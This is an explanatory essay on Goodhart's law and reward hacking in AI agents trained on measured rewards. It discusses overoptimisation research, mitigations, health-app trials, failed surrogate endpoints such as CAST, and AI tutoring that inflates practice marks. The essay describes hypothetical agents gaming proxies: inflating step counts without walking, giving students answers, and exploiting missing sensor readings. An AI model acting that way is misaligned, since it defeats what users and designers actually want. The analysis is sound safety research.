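*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the agent tries many exercise plans and keeps the one followed by the largest drop in the user's resting heart rate. Each reading combines the plan's real effect with luck, such as a cold or a quiet week at work, so luck probably accounts for part of the chosen plan's measured drop.

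*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the target were correlated. People who walk 10,000 steps a day are generally fitter than people who walk 3,000, but the designer can infer very little from this about 40,000 steps a day. At that level, the agent may receive a huge reward even though the user has a stress fracture.

In *causal* Goodhart, the agent's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the target, for example by raising the proxy without affecting the target. A wristband infers steps from arm movements, so the agent could raise the step count by suggesting activities that move the arms without any walking, such as whisking egg whites.

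*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, a user whose insurer gives discounts for steps might put the wristband on the dog. The agent can also be that party, because its designer wants the user to be fit, while its training favours whatever raises the step count. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, which they call a supposed case, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

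Only some forms of adversarial Goodhart require an agent that models people. An agent that searches blindly through exercise plans can still be misled by noise or push the user to extremes. It can also stumble on the egg whites by trial and error and repeat the suggestion because it raised its reward. The user can cheat with the dog without the agent modelling anyone. But an agent that sets out to make a user *report* feeling fitter needs at least a record of what makes that user say so, and to plan this in advance it has to predict the user. Keeping an agent ignorant of people would therefore prevent only this last kind of failure.

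### Picking the best of a thousand plans

Regressional Goodhart is simple to calculate. Let the target be a plan's true benefit $G$, and let the proxy be $M = G + Z$, where $Z$ is measurement noise. Suppose $G$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent measures 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest $M$.

The variance of $M$ is 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winner's proxy averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. To find the true benefit, we need a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give in a more general form:

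$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the expected benefit is about 2.3. The plan delivers half of what the measurement promised.

The chosen plan is still far better for the user than an average one, although without noise in the measurement the agent would have found a better plan, worth 3.2. Searching through more plans also keeps helping. If this were the only kind of Goodhart effect, optimising harder would always help the user, though by less and less.

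*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayesian statistics gives the correction. Here the agent should halve every reading. That corrects the forecast, but the same plan still ranks first. The ranking can change only when some readings are noisier than others. Suppose one plan scores 4 after a week, with noise of variance 1, and another scores 3 after four weeks, with noise of variance 0.25. The corrected estimates are 2.0 and 2.4, so the agent should prefer the plan with the lower score.

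### When rare errors win

The calculation changes if large errors are slightly more common. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the error is independent of the target and has sufficiently heavier tails than the target, choosing options with ever higher proxy scores eventually yields no more of the target than choosing at random.

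A plan's score is the sum of its quality and some noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a good plan and a lot of luck, because a single enormous error is so improbable. If the noise is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the quality of the plan hardly matters.

Suppose the wristband occasionally malfunctions, so that about one reading in 200 has an error above 10. (The noise follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom.) The true benefits of the plans are distributed as before.

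| Plans compared | Winner's proxy, normal noise | Winner's true benefit, normal noise | Winner's true benefit, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | about 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 0.04 |

With the faulty wristband, an agent that compares ten plans serves its user better than one that compares ten thousand. The agent with more plans is more likely to choose one that scored well because the wristband malfunctioned. This can happen without any scheming by the agent, which knows no more about the user than the other agent does.

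Optimising a signal hard can make it worse than useless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the proxy's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, proxy and target become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and find that normally distributed error produces only a very weak form.

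Light tails don't guarantee a good result either, because errors may depend on the target. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the error has light tails and averages zero for every option, but affects only options of middling value. Almost all the most extreme readings then come from those options. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual gain as zero, but working through the example gives a ceiling of 1, the top of the middling range, however hard the agent optimises.

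### Measuring overoptimisation

Comparing more plans is one way to optimise harder, and training a policy for longer is another. To compare them, researchers commonly measure how far behaviour has moved from a starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the chance that the starting policy takes action $x$, and $P(x)$ is the chance under the new policy. Identical policies have a divergence of 0. If a coach used to suggest morning and evening walks equally often and now suggests mornings 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it now *always* makes a suggestion that it used to make once in 10,000 times, the divergence is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. So KL is large when the new policy makes rare behaviour common. It isn't a true distance, since swapping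 $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer, but it serves as one here.

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how reward models fail when language models are optimised hard against them. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the target. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

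They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

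$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The team chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the curve then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

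Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the decline, but proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though the team tried only these two sizes. Reinforcement learning also required much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

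Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the kind of noise in the thousand-plan example can slow the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. One example they suggest is a proxy that has learned to favour longer answers because longer answers were better in its training data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to game the reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models, and current agents are far stronger.

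The decline also occurs in some methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. The study used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

How far an agent can safely go depends on how much it knows about the target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons $M$ and the KL budget $K$:

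$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit only slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

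In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$, without the square root, explained 99.0%, so for small proxies the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

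The result matters for personal agents that would learn from a single user, such as the one Javed wants. A few hundred comparisons support a budget of five or six nats at most, about as much optimisation as choosing the best of several hundred options. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula describes large budgets and simplified rewards. It suggests that such an agent would have to pool data across users or stay fairly close to its original behaviour.

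### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if this is impossible, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. The owner can leave rooms out of the proxy as long as they are together worth no more than any single room it includes.

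This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each situation. Unless the proxy's weights and the true reward's weights point in the same direction, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

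The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for any useful simplification, including a fitness reward made of heart rate, sleep and steps. But it doesn't imply that training will find the bad policies or that they will be very bad. If the set of policies is finite, some non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more forgiving definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, as most sensible proxies would, and a policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, a policy counts as hacking because it does worse than typical human driving. By this standard, a coach that leaves its user a little fitter than the base policy would is not hacking, even if another coach would have done better. The result depends heavily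 on the choice of base policy, since almost any coach would pass when compared with a bad enough one.

A proxy signal can correlate strongly with what people want and still fail when an agent optimises it hard. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The system normally produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In normal operation, the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.88. But the third output has the highest proxy score, so an agent that fully optimises the proxy always produces it, and the average true value falls from 0.74 to 0.40. A designer who checked the proxy against a thousand ordinary outputs would see the third one only about twenty times, and might well be satisfied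 with the overall match.

One response is to repair the proxy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which correcting it through feedback makes it no longer hackable, as Laidlaw and colleagues define the term. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which an agent pursuing a fixed objective produces catastrophic outcomes if it is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour remains safe. The paper also proves that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. That level of capability essentially corresponds to the peak of the overoptimisation curve.

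### Do measured signals behave better?

Most of these experiments optimise a learned model of somebody's judgement, which Silver and Sutton want to replace with measured consequences, so one could object that the results show only that learned reward models are fragile.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) provides some evidence for this objection. It compares two ways of choosing the best of $N$ candidates. With a check that executes each candidate, the true score rose steadily as $N$ grew, up to 0.83. With a learned verifier, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 at 2,048. The paper concludes that reality is the only reward function that a system can't game and can only predict.

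That conclusion is too broad. The execution check did well because passing it was what the designers wanted, so proxy and target were the same thing. For a fitness agent, it helps to split the error in the reward:

$$\text{proxy} - \text{target} = (\text{predicted reading} - \text{actual reading}) + (\text{actual reading} - \text{target}).$$

Waiting for the wristband's reading removes the first bracket, but no amount of waiting removes the second, which is the difference between what the wristband reports and how healthy the user is. Doctors have seen the same problem with drugs that improved a measurement without helping the patient. Gao and colleagues note a similar gap between what raters choose and what people intend, and say that their experiments don't capture it, so their curves concern only the first bracket.

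Measured and hand-written rewards have failed under optimisation too. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The game computed its score correctly, but the score didn't measure what the designers wanted. They also cite a study of hand-written proxies in several environments, where optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. So the target can improve and then decline under exact rewards as well, at least sometimes. But there is no reason to expect the constants in the fitted curves to apply to these rewards, so they can't be used to work out how many months of step-count training are safe for a user.

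The first bracket may also return, because heart rate responds over weeks and a practical agent will probably train partly on a learned prediction of it. That prediction can fail in the same way as a reward model. Measurement has an advantage here, because new readings every week can correct the prediction. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals during optimisation raises the final gain by $\beta d \log k$, provided the constants stay the same. The estimate assumes that the new labels are right about the target. New heart-rate readings correct only the prediction of heart rate, so they don't change the second bracket.

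Tails may also differ between signals. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Resting heart rate has natural limits, so errors in it can't grow without bound unless the software accepts absurd readings. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and other money signals may be too. The risk depends on whether the *error* is heavy-tailed. If a trading agent makes one enormous profit, it may have made a lucky bet or found a good strategy, and its owner can't tell which from the profit alone.

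In one respect, the experiments probably understate the risk of rewarding agents with measured signals. A language model's answer can't alter the gold model that scores it, but a fitness agent acts for months on the person whose body and opinions produce its reward, and may change what that person wants. This creates many more opportunities for causal and adversarial Goodhart.

### What it costs to hold back

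If more optimisation eventually makes results worse, developers can limit it. The most common method is to penalise KL divergence from a trusted starting policy, but this protects less than it seems to. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and gave no better gold score at any given divergence, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while barely diverging from the starting policy, by very rarely producing an extreme error. KL divergence also measures changes in the agent's actions, not in their consequences. If an AI coach tells a user just once to run through chest pain, its policy may have barely changed, even though the user could be badly hurt. Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead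 limiting changes in how often the agent brings about each situation.

The penalty for departing from familiar behaviour also discourages unusual good plans as much as unusual bad ones, which matters particularly for experience-driven agents. If a starting policy based on human behaviour would choose a brilliant plan once in 10,000 times, always choosing it incurs a penalty of 9.2 nats, the same as for a disastrous plan of equal rarity. Silver and Sutton want agents to find strategies that people undervalue, such as AlphaGo's move 37, but a tight limit on the penalty rules out many of them. An agent trained without human data may also have no sensible starting policy to stay near.

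A divergence budget is harder to set for a long series of decisions, because divergence adds up over them. A total of 10 nats spread over a year of daily prompts allows about 0.027 nats a day, enough to shift an even choice between morning and evening to 62–38. A budget large enough for useful coaching over the year would also let the agent behave very strangely for a week.

Early stopping avoids the decline if developers know when to stop, but they can't judge this from the proxy, because it keeps rising. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. Calculating it requires a steady supply of true rewards. For a fitness agent, that might mean regular examinations by a doctor who doesn't see the wristband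 data, and these would be expensive and still imperfect. Early stopping also conflicts with the proposal for agents that keep learning for years, because an agent that has stopped learning won't adapt when its user gets injured or changes jobs.

Developers can also cap the reward. If steps above 10,000 a day earn nothing, the agent has no reason to push anyone to walk 40,000, and a large sensor error can't dominate the total. But the agent also becomes indifferent to differences beyond the cap. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, so it would treat a bad day and a ruinous one the same.

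Combining signals helps most against noise. In the thousand-plan example, averaging two equally noisy and independent measurements raises the winner's expected benefit from 2.3 to 2.6, and averaging four raises it to 2.9. The gain from averaging is smaller if the measurements share errors, as two figures from the same wristband may. Averaging also does little about things that none of the signals measure. Manheim and Garrabrant expect several metrics to behave in much the same way as one, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, regards some distortion as unavoidable.

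How the signals are combined also matters. A weighted sum lets the agent trade sleep for steps, as with the tired parent's walk at five in the morning. Basing the reward on only the worst signal prevents that trade, but then a loose sensor that reports no sleep can hold the reward at its minimum for weeks, however well the agent coaches.

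## What happens when the reward is a health measurement or an exam score?

Researchers have built small versions of the fitness coach that Silver and Sutton describe. These systems choose which message to send to someone's phone, then learn from whether the person walks, takes a pill or brushes their teeth. In trials, they have improved the measured behaviour somewhat. It is harder to tell whether they make anyone healthier, because a measurement can improve while patients do worse, as happened in two large clinical trials.

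### Apps that learn from steps, pills and toothbrushes

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe one of the largest trials so far, Google's PEARL, in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. They enrolled 13,463 American Fitbit users who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days. The first group got no messages, and the second got random ones. The third got messages chosen by fixed rules, based on their answers to a survey about what kept them from exercising. The fourth got messages chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm.

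The algorithm made one decision per user per day. It picked one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and sent a message at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which makes 12 possible actions. Its information about each user included age, gender, education, the survey answers, step counts from before the study, and the past week's steps and reactions to messages. The reward was

$$r = \frac{\text{steps in the 24 hours after the message} - \text{usual steps}}{\text{usual steps}}.$$

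The algorithm receives a reward of 0.1 when a user who normally walks 4,000 steps walks 400 more, or when one who normally walks 7,000 walks 700 more. With this reward, the designers chose to value an extra step from an inactive user more highly. The team retrained the model every week on all users' data together, so the agent did not learn from one person alone.

In the first month, the algorithm's users increased their daily steps by 296 more than people who got no messages, and by 218 more than people who got random ones. In the second month, these differences shrank to 210 and 147. The team had planned to judge the algorithm by comparing it with the random and fixed-rule groups in the second month, and neither difference was statistically significant. So there is decent evidence that the messages helped at first, and weaker evidence that the algorithm's learning still helped after two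 months.

The untreated group also walked more, taking 390 more steps a day in the first month than before the study, perhaps because spring was coming or because joining a study is motivating. The algorithm's users walked 676 more, so anyone who judged the algorithm by its own reward would have credited it with more than twice the increase it produced. The algorithm could still learn which message works best, since a rise that follows every message equally doesn't change their ranking, but the reward is a poor measure of the agent's value.

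The algorithm also needed only a simple user model. Usual step count, weight and age influenced it most. The fixed rules used survey answers about each person's obstacles but did no better than chance. Some of their messages assumed that users had pavements or stairs nearby, and users' comments suggested this was often wrong.

PEARL followed HeartSteps, a series of trials in which an app decides up to five times a day whether to suggest some activity. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day version for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the step count, so going from 500 to 1,000 steps raised the reward as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000. The agent therefore gains less from pushing an active user to extremes. Because the algorithm partly randomises its choices, chance alone can make it look as if it has learned a user's habits. *Did we personalize?*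 (2023) uses resampling to test for this in data from 91 users.

The DIAMANTE trial found a larger effect, but its evidence is weaker. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by an estimated 19% in the group whose texts were chosen by an algorithm, against 1.6% in the group sent random texts and 3.9% in the group sent only a weekly question about mood. But on the first day the algorithm's group averaged 2,277 steps, while the other two averaged about 3,500 and 3,700. This difference may be due to chance, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise without any help.

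*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes another trial, which gave electronic pill bottles to 60 people with diabetes and sent 29 of them daily texts. An algorithm varied features of the texts, such as positive or negative framing. Over six months, average adherence was 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The comparison group got no texts, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of being reminded.

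Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, decides twice a day whether to prompt them to brush. Its designers score each brushing by its length in seconds, subtract the seconds of excessive pressure and cap the result at 180, as *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) explains. Rewarding brushing time alone would favour scrubbing hard for ten minutes. The algorithm learns from this score minus a penalty for prompts that may wear the user out, while the researchers judge it by the score without that penalty, according to *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022). The sensor readings are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but specialists added the cap and the penalties because they foresaw particular harms, which is close to the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind.

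These trials offered little opportunity for reward hacking. In PEARL, the algorithm could choose only among messages that behavioural scientists had written or checked, and users could dismiss them. An agent that writes its own messages, plans training or adjusts medicines has far more ways to raise its reward. PEARL and DIAMANTE also measured success with step counts, the same signal that the algorithms maximised. Such a trial can show that the algorithm raised step counts, but not whether users' health improved as well.

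### When a better reading means more deaths

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a successful example. Lowering blood pressure doesn't make anyone feel better, but trials had amply shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to show that their drugs lowered blood pressure.

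The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do to deserve this trust. In the usual summary, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis, there are four conditions. The treatment must improve the true outcome, it must improve the surrogate, and the two must be correlated. Finally, once we know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives the formal version of this last condition, which is roughly

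$$\lambda_T(t \mid S, Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S).$$

Here $\lambda_T(t)$ is the rate at which people suffer the true outcome at time $t$, $S$ is the history of the surrogate, and $Z$ is the treatment.

Suppose two coaches both bring their users to an average of 8,000 steps a day, one through daily walks and the other through exhausting weekend treks. If the second coach's users get injured more often, the choice of coach affects health in a way the step count misses, so the condition fails. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this demanding condition probably unrealistic. In practice, the condition can also appear to be met when it isn't, because a small study may fail to detect a remaining effect of treatment.

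The condition is especially hard to apply to a learning agent because it relates a surrogate to a particular treatment. The agent's treatment is its policy, which changes with every round of training. Evidence that step counts tracked health under last year's policy doesn't establish that they will under a later policy that raises step counts in new ways.

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra, irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that drugs which suppress these beats would save lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this, and its doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients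 to a drug or a placebo.

The organisers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. By then, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on them (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*. In 1991 the organisers stopped a third drug, moricizine, also because of excess deaths.

An agent rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have scored very well with these patients, because doctors had selected only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. Watching for milder harm would not have helped much either, since fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991). Without the placebo group, a doctor could easily have blamed the deaths on the patients' heart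 disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors have since applied the trial's result too broadly, to many heart patients unlike those in the trial.

Blood sugar is a more disputed case. Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past two or three months. The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to either intensive treatment, with a target below 6%, or standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%. The organisers ended the intensive treatment after about three and a half years, when 257 people in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group had died, according to *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk*.

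Many doctors suspect that hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, caused the excess deaths. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group, but the cause of the deaths is still unsettled. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis that adjusts for patients who switched treatment, reports that intensive treatment reduced deaths. That result depends on the statistical model, so the direct comparison of randomised groups, which found the excess deaths, is the safer guide to what the intensive strategy did.

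*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with another large trial, ADVANCE. ADVANCE's intensive group also reached an HbA1c of 6.4%, but without excess deaths, and only 2.7% had severe hypoglycaemia. ADVANCE's patients started with lower blood sugar, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, an agent rewarded on HbA1c alone would have had no reason to prefer one of these treatments to the other. ACCORD's doctors had a target at which they could stop, but an agent rewarded for every further drop would have no such stopping point. Its designers could add a penalty for hypoglycaemia, but only if they already knew it mattered.

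The trials show that a respected measurement can mislead people who treat it as a goal. Neither tested an AI agent, so they don't show how often one would find and exploit a difference between a measurement and the outcome it stands for. CAST also supports part of Silver and Sutton's case, because experts had judged that the drugs would save lives and the measured consequences proved them wrong. But those consequences were deaths, counted over months against a placebo group, and an agent trained on heart-monitor readings would never have received that signal.

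### Practice marks and exam marks

Silver and Sutton describe a tutor whose reward is the learner's exam results. But exams happen only a few times a year, so a developer who wants fast training has a strong reason to use practice marks, which arrive every day.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separates the two. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some students had only their books and notes, while others also had a plain chat with GPT-4. A third group had a version of GPT-4 with the correct solutions,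 teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice mark | Unaided exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 giving hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Marks run from 0 to 1, and the lower two rows are the averages in the first row plus the estimated effects. The plain chat raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The hints raised practice marks by 127% and left exam marks almost unchanged.

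If an agent rewarded on practice marks could offer only the plain chat or no help, it would have learned to offer the chat, which left students worse at mathematics. If it could also offer the hints, it would have chosen them, and they did no measurable harm. But a tutor that learns for itself isn't limited to options that researchers thought of. The students' most common message to the plain chat was "What is the answer?", and the chat answered it correctly only 51% of the time. A tutor that has the correct solutions and gives them to students would bring practice marks close to 1. Nobody tested that policy in the experiment, but a reward for practice marks favours it over the hints, and students would probably learn little from it.

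Bastani and colleagues have good evidence that students were copying. The plain-chat group got lower practice marks on problems where GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly, but showed no clear further loss on the matching exam problems. Students who had studied the faulty reasoning would probably have carried it into the exam. The plain-chat students also didn't realize they had learned less than the others.

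AI help can improve learning, despite this experiment's result. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, hints written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% with no help. The help needs to leave the student some thinking to do, and a practice mark contains almost no information about whether it does.

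An unaided exam is a much better reward, as long as whoever earns the reward can't interfere with the exam. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating on the standard multiple-choice test that Chicago schools gave pupils every year. They searched for classes whose marks jumped one year and fell the next, and in which many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. It isn't clear from the data whether staff altered answer sheets or gave pupils the answers.

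Cheating increased when more depended on the scores. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and it soon began holding back pupils who failed. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a typical rate of 1.1%. The city didn't close and restaff any elementary schools on probation during those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

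In 2002 Chicago let Jacob and Levitt retest more than a hundred classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. On the official test, classes they had flagged for likely cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, compared with a city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain was 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns gained 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest. Analyzing the answers alone was a much weaker way to detect cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half a class in simulated data, their method missed over 40% of cases.

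A tutor can inflate exam marks without altering any answer sheets, for example by working out which questions tend to come up and drilling students only on those. A second exam that doesn't affect the tutor's reward would expose this, as the retest did in Chicago. The school would have to keep paying for the second exam and resist the temptation to use it for training because it is the better exam.

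### Is a body harder to fool than a judge?

One argument for measured rewards is that an agent rewarded for lowering someone's blood sugar has to affect their body, while an agent rewarded with ratings can score well by pleasing people without helping them. PEARL partly supports this. Its users gave a thumbs up to 79% of the messages they rated in the least-liked theme and 90% in the most-liked, so approval didn't distinguish much between themes, and this feedback was not among the information that most influenced the algorithm. The drawback of a measured reward is that the agent is rewarded for a reading, which depends on a device and on someone agreeing to wear it.

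DIAMANTE counted steps with participants' own phones, and the researchers gave no instructions about when to carry them. A text reporting yesterday's total might make someone walk more, or just carry the phone more without walking more, and either would raise the reward. The team also dropped five people whose phones recorded more than 20,000 steps on over a quarter of days, apparently because of a fault. Pill bottles have a similar weakness, because the cap records that somebody opened the bottle, but the patient may not have swallowed anything.

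Missing readings are probably a bigger problem than wrong ones. Suppose a user has equal numbers of good and bad days, and walks 8,000 steps on good days and 3,000 on bad ones, for an average of 5,500. The agent's reminders annoy her on bad days, so she stops wearing her wristband on those days. If the reward function skips days without data, her recorded average rises 45% to 8,000, though she walks no more than before. If it counts those days as zero, her recorded average falls to 4,000, and the agent can raise it 37.5%, back to 5,500, by persuading her to wear the band on bad days, even if she walks no more.

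Such gaps are common. Lee and colleagues could analyse only 7,711 of PEARL's 13,463 participants. Some of the rest had never been eligible, but 1,511 had too few days of data, and the gaps were not random. In DIAMANTE, people in the algorithm's group were missing 14 days of step data on average, compared with 26 in the weekly-message group. Death also stops the readings, so in CAST a reward that averaged irregular heartbeats over the patients still wearing a monitor would have been very high while leaving out the patients who died.

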